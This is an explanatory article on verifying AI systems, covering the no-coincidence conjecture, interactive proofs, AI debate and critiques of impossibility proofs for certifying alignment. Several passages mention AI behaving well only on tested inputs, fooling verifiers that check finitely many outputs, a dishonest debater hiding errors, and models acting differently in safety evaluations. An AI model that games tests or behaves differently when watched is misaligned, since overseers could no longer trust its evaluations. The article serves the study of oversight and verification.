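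If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The proof converts any ordinary circuit $C$ with $n$ inputs into a reversible circuit on three $n$-bit blocks, $x$, $y$ and $z$, that leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged and flips every bit of $z$ if $C(x) = 0$. An input with $z$ all zeros gives an output with $z$ all zeros exactly when $C(x) = 1$. The reversible circuit therefore has property $P$ exactly when $C$ never outputs 1, which is coNP-complete to decide.

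### Arguments about the conjecture

The centre's researchers believe that NP differs from coNP, but that the gap between 99% and 100% is large enough for their conjecture to be true anyway. A checker that must be right about 99% of random circuits can accept anything that looks unusual, such as a circuit with too many gates of one type. In the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, they report that small circuits with the property have an obvious structure, but acknowledge that larger ones may not. They add that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

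One commenter there objects that most mathematical truths have no explanation beyond "we checked it and it's true". If a program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation shorter than the run itself. The reply is that such facts are not surprising enough to count. Ten bits can describe about a thousand programs, so about ten of them should have any given feature that occurs with a 1% chance. Property $P$ is so unlikely that it should not occur by chance in any large circuit. This answers the objection's example, but it doesn't show that the reason for $P$ must be short.

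Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, is sceptical for a related reason. When a circuit or network does have such an unlikely property, the explanation might by default be completely inscrutable. A counterexample would need an explanation too long to write down, and deliberate obfuscation is not enough to produce one. If someone obfuscates the circuit that flips every bit, the advice can consist of the original circuit and the random choices the obfuscator made, and a checker can repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. This explanation is short, even if nobody who sees only the obfuscated circuit can find it.

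A counterexample to the conjecture would be hard to exhibit. Another commenter points out that a proof that every circuit in some infinite family has the property could serve as advice for the whole family. A less direct refutation remains possible, but it would prove that NP differs from coNP, and so that P differs from NP. This is because if NP equalled coNP, the property $P$ would have short certificates and the conjecture would be true (assuming, as everyone in the discussion does, that fewer than 1% of random circuits have $P$). If the conjecture is true, the centre expects it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. No proof or refutation had appeared by December 2026.

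A simpler version of the conjecture is known to be true. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability 1%. The resulting graph should have a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. If a large graph of this kind has far more, well over ten million in this case, a short advice string can convince a checker that only has time to read the list of edges. The centre's researchers moved on to circuits because they found this setting too simple to be informative.

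### Stronger versions and random networks

The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows how to bring it closer to 100%, under an extra assumption. Say that a circuit fools a checker if the circuit lacks $P$ but some advice makes the checker accept it. A violating input and the advice together certify this, so the problem of recognising such circuits is in NP. Recognising circuits that lack $P$ is NP-complete, so there is a translation $f$ that sends every circuit that fools the checker to one that lacks $P$, and every other circuit to one that has $P$.

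The new checker uses advice about both $C$ and $f(C)$. If $C$ has the property, so does $f(C)$, and good advice exists for both. If the old checker wrongly accepts $C$, then $f(C)$ lacks the property, so the new checker has a second chance to reject $C$. The extra assumption is that it does so for at least some fixed share of these circuits. If that share is a half, ten rounds reduce the error from 1% to about 0.001%.

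Each round can also raise the exponent in the checker's running time, so that time may grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. This is why the method does not reach 100%, which would prove NP = coNP. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that the amplified version, with its growing running time, still seems plausible.

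Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they first show that a wide network with random weights behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs, exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not because its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4. In a random ReLU network, the correlation between two inputs that start uncorrelated rises to 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. ReLU meets the condition if its average is subtracted from every output.

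Their conjecture is about random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each −1 or 1, and $n$ outputs. The property meant to be unlikely is that no input makes every output negative. Each of the $2^n$ possible inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of violating it, which gives only one expected violation, so about 37% of random networks would have the property if their outputs behaved independently. That is too common to count as a coincidence, and it conflicts with the requirement that 99% of random networks have no valid advice. Aaronson's talk has a version with $2n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, which restores the $2^n$ expected violations.

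Neural networks also differ from random reversible circuits, whose outputs are provably exponentially close to independent. A neural network may need exponential width to get that close. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They argue that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and one should expect to find them in AI models.

### Estimating behaviour from structure

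The Alignment Research Center is interested in these conjectures because a developer may want to know how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and running the model on random inputs is impractical if the answer is once in $10^{18}$ runs. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million runs. About three million runs are then enough for a rough estimate of each probability, and multiplying the three estimates gives $10^{-18}$.

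The general aim, which the centre calls the matching sampling principle, is an estimator that takes as input a network's weights and an explanation of its structure. The explanation may be about as long as the network and need not make sense to a human. Given the computing time of $N$ runs, the estimator should be at least as accurate as an average over $N$ random runs. The estimator also has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, which prevents the explanation from just containing the answer.

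The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. Roughly, it may never assume that inputs it has not tried resemble those it has. Suppose that a network takes 20 bits, that a crude analysis predicts an output of 0, and that the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information has to give 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, and needs an explanation before it can give a higher number. The rule is this strict because a model might have learned to behave well on exactly the inputs that people test.

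An explanation can also show which inputs to test. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, and only the first ten bits affect the output. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. If an explanation identifies the ten bits, an estimator can find the exact percentage in 1,024 runs, one for each setting of those bits.

The centre has achieved its aim for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate the average output of a given feedforward network over normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them. This is easy for a single unit. If the weighted sum $z$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU$(z)$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Estimating that average by random sampling,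 with a typical error of 0.001, would take about 340,000 samples.

In later layers the sums are no longer exactly normal, and they depend on one another. The algorithm therefore keeps a list of statistics called cumulants and updates it layer by layer. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. Keeping more of them takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate.

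For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reaches a mean squared error on the order of $\varepsilon^2$ in about $n/\varepsilon^2$ steps, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors. In tests on random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events.

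These results are consistent with the hardness of verification. The accuracy is an average over random weights, so the method may fail on a network built from a 3SAT formula. A small estimated probability also does not prove that no violation exists. Trained networks are far from random, and *Competing with sampling* reports only partial progress on networks with one hidden layer and a trained output layer.

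Somebody also has to find the explanation. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, analysing finished weights may be hopeless in the worst case because of obfuscation. The centre therefore hopes to build the explanation during training, recording each new structure as it forms, using about as much computation as the training does. The essay says that the centre does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice.

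### Compact proofs

Explanations can also shorten proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and co-authors proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to name the largest of several numbers. They trained 151 such models and tried 102 proof strategies.

The simplest strategy is to run the model on every input. Each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, so this takes $64^4$ runs, or about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. The strategies in between use what the researchers learned about the model, which attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. One of them mainly has to consider combinations of three numbers, of which there are only $64^3$, or 262,144. Shorter proofs required more understanding of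 the model but generally gave weaker guarantees.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being verified. Suppose that the right answer leads by 3 points and that a short proof ignores 100 small effects, each worth up to 0.1 points in either direction. In the worst case they add up to 10 points, so the proof fails. If their signs are independent and random, the total is typically about 1 point, and the answer is almost certainly right. Proving that the effects do not all have the same sign may take as much work as computing them.

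In 2024, Wilson Wu and co-authors extended the method to another kind of small network, trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proofs ran only three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks.

The centre thinks that proofs will not scale to large networks, and prefers explanations that assume independence until someone points out a reason to doubt it. For the models that Gross and co-authors studied, the centre produced estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were, but without a proof's guarantee.

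The centre compares such explanations by counting how many bits of surprise remain. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs 1. The circuit's top and bottom halves each compute a value from the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines the two values.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
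| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit, because the output could have been 0 or 1. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three-quarters of the time, so noticing the gate makes each output less surprising. The last explanation, a complete proof, shows that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so one half always outputs 1.

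### Letting the checker ask questions

A certificate is a fixed text. A checker who instead asks a prover random questions can confirm much more, even if the prover is dishonest. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. It checks the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of zeros and ones.

Take $g(x, y) = xy + x$. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the prover claims that the sum is 3. The first round goes like this:

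1. The prover adds up $g$ over $y$ only and sends the result as a polynomial in $x$. Here that is $g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 2x = 3x$.
2. The checker adds its values at 0 and 1. This gives 0 + 3 = 3, which matches the claim.
3. The checker picks a random number for $x$, such as 5, and computes $3 \cdot 5 = 15$. The prover now has to show that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15$.

The new claim has one fewer variable. In the second round, the prover sends $g(5, y) = 5y + 5$, and the checker confirms that 5 + 10 = 15. The checker then picks a random $y$, such as 4, for which the prover's polynomial gives 25. No variables are left, so the checker can compute $g(5, 4) = 20 + 5 = 25$ directly.

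Now suppose the prover falsely claims a sum of 4. The first polynomial's values at 0 and 1 must add up to 4, so the prover cannot send $3x$. It could send $4x$, but $4x$ and $3x$ agree only at $x = 0$. At $x = 5$, $4x$ gives 20 instead of the true value, 15, so the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. The checker misses the false claim only if, in some round, it happens to pick a number where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. In practice, all arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers short. With 300 variables, degree 3 in each and a prime near $2^{61}$, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most $900/2^{61}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-16}$.

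This applies to safety because polynomials can represent logic, with $xy$ for $x$ AND $y$ and $1 - x$ for NOT $x$. The sum counts the inputs that violate a property, so the network is safe if the sum is zero. A circuit with 300 inputs and 10,000 gates becomes a formula with 10,300 variables, one for each input and gate. The protocol takes 10,300 short rounds, although the sum has $2^{10300}$ terms. Safe circuits therefore always have quick interactive proofs, even if some have no short certificate. Unlike a certificate, a record of the conversation can't be used to convince anyone else, because a prover who knew the questions in advance could have faked it.

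Adi Shamir built on this work to prove that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE. This result, known as IP = PSPACE, means that such a checker can verify a prover's claim that a ReLU network or a fixed-precision recurrent network is safe. It does not extend to the EXPSPACE-complete problem about transformers that read texts of any length. Using two provers who cannot communicate with each other extends interactive proofs to every problem in NEXP, because the checker can compare the provers' answers.

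Interaction makes the checker's task easy, but an honest prover still has to add up an exponential number of terms to write the first polynomial, unless it knows a shortcut.

### Debate between two provers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. If both play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. A judge can already do this by questioning a single prover, so debate does not enlarge the class of problems the judge can decide. Its advantage is that the judge needs no algebra, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

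A debate about whether a network satisfies a safety property can be very short. One debater claims that it does, the other answers with an input that violates the property, and the judge runs the network on that input. If the second debater can't produce such an input, the first one wins. This is reliable only if the second debater would find a violation whenever one exists, and that search is NP-hard.

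Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed how much computation the debaters need in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their protocols are for questions that a long but feasible computation can answer, including computations that use randomness or consult human judgement. In the simplest case, one debater describes a computation of, say, a million steps. The other runs it too and points to the first wrong step, so the judge has to check only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The honest debater still has to work out the answer, so the protocols do not make coNP-complete questions feasible.

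A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a certain 2,048-bit number is prime, splits the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. The opponent can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but cannot tell which range contains a factor, so cannot say which claim is false. Splitting the ranges further does not help.

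In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers let the second debater assign probabilities to the smaller claims instead of having to name the false one. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. The proof requires a stability assumption, roughly that tiny changes in those probabilities do not affect the main conclusion.

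### Checking one run

A prover's help can also make it cheaper to check a single run than to repeat it. When a transformer reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights multiplies a weight table $W$ by a table $X$ that holds the values for all the tokens. This takes a billion multiplications. Suppose that an untrusted company claims that the result is $Y$. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s checks this with only three million:

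1. Choose a list $r$ of 1,000 random numbers.
2. Compute $Xr$, and then $W(Xr)$, which takes two million multiplications.
3. Compute $Yr$, which takes another million, and compare the results.

If $Y$ is correct, the two results are equal. If even one entry of $Y$ is wrong, the chance that they are still equal is at most about 1 in $2^{61}$ when the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near $2^{61}$.

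The checker must still receive the values in every layer and itself apply steps such as ReLU. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum removed most of this work in *Delegating Computation* (2008) by using the sum-check protocol to check the computation from the output back to the input, one layer at a time. For circuits with a regular structure, the checker's time grows roughly with the length of the input and the number of layers rather than the number of gates. The prover's work stays polynomial in the size of the circuit.

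Such checks need exact arithmetic, so they suit quantised networks better than floating-point ones. Freivalds's method saves little time on a single token, since reading the weights already takes about as long as using them. Like any check of one run, these checks cover only that run's prompt.

### Stating the property

All of these protocols except debate need a mathematical statement to check. Aaronson raises this as an obvious difficulty with using theorems like IP = PSPACE to make a powerful AI system tell the truth. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as a formula, and Aaronson suggests that doing so may be 90% of the problem.

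The objection is weaker for narrower properties such as "never outputs this token" and "never advises 'clear of conflict' when another aircraft is directly ahead", which are already precise. Debate also avoids part of the difficulty, because a human judge can decide a small question without a formal definition. The guarantee then depends on the judge, and an honest debater can lose if the judge would consistently get some of those questions wrong.

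## Arguments that AI alignment cannot be certified

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend. Several papers use theorems about verification to argue that nobody can ever certify alignment. An influential early example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), argues that a superintelligent system could run any program, so an algorithm that always predicted whether the system would do harm could also solve the halting problem.

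### Building from proven parts

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people have already written down what they want as a program, called the judge. The judge takes an input and the AI's output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input.

If a model can be any program, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every model whether it is aligned. Melo and colleagues also adapt the argument for the halting problem, using a model that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves exactly when the verdict is "aligned".

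They conclude that developers should build aligned systems from the start instead of testing arbitrary ones afterwards. A developer would begin with components proved to be aligned and combine them only through operations proved to preserve alignment. This gives infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to be aligned. The operations need their own proof because combining aligned components can produce a system that isn't aligned. For example, if two components never output a number above 10, the sum of their outputs can still exceed 10.

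The main example is a filter. The judge checks each output at run time, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fallback that the judge is known to accept. This works for any model that always stops, however obscure its weights are, and nobody has to verify the model on all inputs.

The filter needs a judge fast enough to run every time, an acceptable fallback for every input, and a property that can be judged from one input and one output. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a case that fails the last requirement, in which answers that are each harmless reveal dangerous information when someone combines them. Melo and colleagues themselves say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

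The judge also has nothing to check if the model never finishes. A language model with a token limit always finishes, but an agent that calls it in a loop may not. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter. A longer version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), also proposes an objective in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any reward. A counter guarantees that the system stops, but the objective does so only if the system actually pursues it, which is the kind of property they wanted to verify.

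They also claim that alignment is decidable for any system that always halts. This is true if inputs have at most $L$ bits, because an algorithm can try them all, but false if inputs can have any length. For any program P, consider a system that reads a number $n$, runs P for $n$ steps, and outputs a forbidden token if P has stopped by then. The system always halts, but it outputs the token on some input if and only if P eventually stops, so deciding whether it can output the token would solve the halting problem. Real systems usually have an input limit, so the claim applies to them, though trying $2^L$ inputs is rarely feasible.

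### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, where "fast" means running in polynomial time. The argument has two theorems:

- **The semantic barrier.** A sound and complete verifier cannot be fast. For ReLU networks this relies on the NP-completeness of reachability and assumes that P differs from NP. For Turing-complete systems it follows from Rice's theorem.
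- **The statistical barrier.** A sound and fast verifier cannot be complete. It has time for only finitely many queries, and some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers to all of them. The verifier must therefore give both the same verdict. If it certifies both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete.

Agarwal illustrates both with a classifier that has one parameter, θ. Its input $x$ is a number from 0 to 1, and it outputs 1 if $x > θ$ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when $x$ is between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that queries no input in this range cannot tell them apart.

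However, a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. This check is sound and complete, and it takes one step. Agarwal's definitions allow it, because the verifier receives the system itself and its time limit depends on the length of the parameters. The proof of the second theorem fails at the step from equal answers to equal verdicts, because the two systems have different parameters, which the verifier can read.

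Queries also work better here than the example suggests. At $x = 0.05$, the classifier outputs 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so querying that point gives the right verdict for every θ except 0.05 itself. Agarwal proves that a sound verifier with $n$ queries can wrongly reject a range of aligned classifiers at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide, but the proof fixes the queries before placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned where they are least useful.

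The problem extends beyond toy classifiers to ReLU networks whose inputs can be any real numbers. No finite number of queries is enough to determine whether such a network's output grows without limit as the first input increases and the others stay at 0, because the output may change direction beyond the largest input tried. But it can be determined from the weights in a single pass. When the first input $t$ is large enough, every unit's weighted sum has the form $at + b$. The unit outputs $at + b$ if $a$ is positive, or if $a$ is 0 and $b$ is positive, and otherwise it outputs 0. Computing $a$ and $b$ layer by layer gives their values for the network's output, which grows without limit exactly when its $a$ is positive.

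This is a semantic property over an unbounded set of inputs, and the check is sound, complete and fast. So the second theorem is false for verifiers that read weights. The first theorem is also too broad, because Agarwal states it for every non-trivial alignment property.

A narrower version of the trilemma still holds. If the property is that no allowed input produces a forbidden output, no verifier for ReLU networks is sound, complete and fast unless P equals NP. This follows from the hardness of reachability alone. Agarwal claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, but in that case a verifier with access to the weights could decide this kind of property in polynomial time.

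The second theorem applies to anyone who can only send inputs and look at outputs, such as an outside tester without the weights. Extending it to verifiers who have the weights would require something like the Black-Box Hypothesis, which is unproved and concerns circuits with finitely many inputs.

Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For these models, the relevant part of the first theorem is NP-hardness rather than undecidability.

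The paper includes an experiment meant to confirm the trilemma. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A simple method that computes a range for each unit certified boxes covering up to 49% of this region, but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. This shows a weakness of that method, not a general limit, because 32 units divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete verifier could settle the question with at most 529 small linear programs. The network may also violate the property somewhere in the region, since it was right on only 95% of a test grid.

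### Systems that modify themselves

A certificate for a system may not apply after the system changes its own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify in advance that safety will survive such a change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

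The central theorem concerns a fixed update rule that turns each program into its successor. It asks whether a program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. No algorithm can decide this for every program, provided that:

- the successor's behaviour depends only on what the original program computes, not on how its code is written;
- a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor;
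- at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

This theorem is correct. Under these conditions, "the update leaves safety unchanged" is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

The theorem does not show that no algorithm can decide whether a program *known* to be safe will have a safe successor, as Gumbau Mezquita infers. The difficulty may come entirely from not knowing whether the current program is safe, as it does in the paper's own example. There, "safe" means that a program gives an output on every input, and the successor gives an output on no input except possibly 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right.

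One can prove the weaker claim that, for some update rules, no algorithm can always predict whether a safe system's successor will also be safe. Suppose the current system only prints the text of some program P. Printing the text is harmless, so this system is safe. Its successor runs P and then prints a forbidden token. The successor is therefore unsafe exactly when P halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every P.

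A lasting certificate is easy to give for some update rules. For example, a rule could keep a fixed output filter and allow changes to everything else. The system's behaviour could then keep changing forever without the system ever outputting a forbidden token. This contradicts the claim that only unchanging systems can have a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply under such restrictions, but points out that they reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement.

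The paper also argues against using one AI to supervise another, on the grounds that an adequate supervisor would itself be a self-modifying system that needs supervision. But a supervisor doesn't have to modify itself, since a fixed, simple program can check a proof about a far more complicated one.

Another theorem is that a system can fool, at every stage, any verifier that inspects only finitely many outputs per stage. For example, if the tests at stage $t$ are the inputs 0 to $t$, the system can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The theorem is correct, but like Agarwal's second theorem, it does not cover verifiers that read the program.

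Gumbau Mezquita argues against Melo and colleagues using Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. An algorithm can check any one finite machine, but the theorem rules out a general method for checking all possible finite machines at once. A guarantee for a particular machine with a fixed amount of memory doesn't require such a method.

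### A cleaner result about updates

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more careful theorem about gates, which are programs that decide whether to accept a proposed update. It proves that no gate that always stops can accept all genuine improvements and nothing else. The theorem also has a computer-checked version.

The proof uses the same trick as the argument by Melo and colleagues. The proposed update runs the gate on itself and improves performance exactly when the gate rejects it.

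Keeping the gate's code secret makes such an update harder to write, but the update still exists. Randomizing the gate does not help either if it must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every update.

The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate that accepts an update only when it comes with a valid proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, although it rejects infinitely many good ones.

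Both guarantees are possible if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit. The trick then fails because the update would have to run the gate, and the gate takes longer than the limit. However, this score can rise while the program becomes able to solve fewer tasks. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five.

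*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives an example of a gate that reads the parameters. Suppose the current system's behaviour is at least a distance $m$ from anything unsafe, and changing the parameters by a distance $r$ changes the behaviour by at most $Lr$. Then any parameter change smaller than $m/L$ is safe, and the gate can accept it without testing the new system.

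Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, an early language model, allowing changes to 147,456 added weights. The gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones. Scrivens has proven bounds on $L$ only for up to 17,408 weights, so at this size the guarantee depends on an estimate. Small changes add up, so someone eventually has to establish a new margin, but a system can change between these checks and remain certified.

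### Choosing what to build

The usual reply to undecidability is that nobody has to certify arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point against Alfonseca and colleagues. It argues that developers can write programs that are easier to verify, and can design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. It compares such an AI to a person, who could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper but chooses what to do for reasons. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) likewise argues that Rice's theorem does not in general make it impossible to decide whether a machine is contained or moral.

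Some programming languages already restrict design in this way. A commenter in the forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* cites Coq and Idris, whose type systems can ensure that every program they accept halts. To ensure this, they also reject some programs that would halt. The guarantee covers only halting, so an accepted program can still print a forbidden token.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts this reply in theory but doubts that it will matter in practice, because most AI researchers do not work on safety and so are unlikely to choose designs for ease of proof. This argument is about incentives, so mathematics cannot settle it. It is somewhat persuasive for trained networks, because developers choose the architecture and training method, but training sets the weights, usually to optimize performance alone. Certified training also optimizes for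 ease of proof, but it has greatly reduced accuracy, even on small images.

Restricting design therefore looks most practical for the software around a network, such as output filters, step limits and permissions. The network itself can then stay hard to analyse, if the property being verified depends only on what this software lets through. CSER also concedes that complex systems may be hard to predict in practice even where no theorem rules out predicting them.

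### Partial guarantees

Agarwal's definitions allow only the verdicts "aligned" and "unaligned", but a verifier can also return "unknown". The developer can then try a stronger method, change the system, or prove the property for fewer inputs.

Restricting the inputs can make a proof feasible, but then someone must ensure that the system receives only those inputs. For some systems, a simple program can check this and switch to a fallback when an input lies outside the verified range. Checking is much harder for a chatbot, whose users can type anything.

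Probabilistic guarantees avoid the hardness of exact verification by using random tests to show that failures are rare. But Großmann argues that even a tiny failure rate matters for a system that people use millions of times. At one failure per million uses, a billion uses a day would produce about a thousand failures. Estimating the failure rate this way also assumes that real inputs resemble the tests and that the system behaves the same in tests as in use. Attackers will try to find inputs unlike the tests. Großmann also cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often in those evaluations.

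Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state what kind of guarantee it gives, which inputs it covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure came from an internal set of test prompts, so it does not put an upper limit on how often GPT-4 fails on other prompts.

### Proving the wrong property

All these impossibility proofs start from a mathematical definition of what the system should do, so they would apply even if everyone agreed on that definition. Finding the right definition is a separate problem that faster verification would not solve. If P equalled NP and there were a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, a developer could check whether a ReLU network ever gives a forbidden output, but not whether the list of forbidden outputs was right.

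Großmann argues that human values do not provide a single fixed definition of alignment, because people disagree and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI. The right definition can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one example, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, and no check of the network's weights could have revealed that in advance.

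A proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI tries to deal with this by combining a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. Großmann objects that its guarantees are only as good as the specification and the model. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes a similar point. The website expresses deep concern about superintelligence, but the page does not ask for a proof that a superintelligence would be good, because a proof about an AI's behaviour may fail if people are wrong about how the world works.
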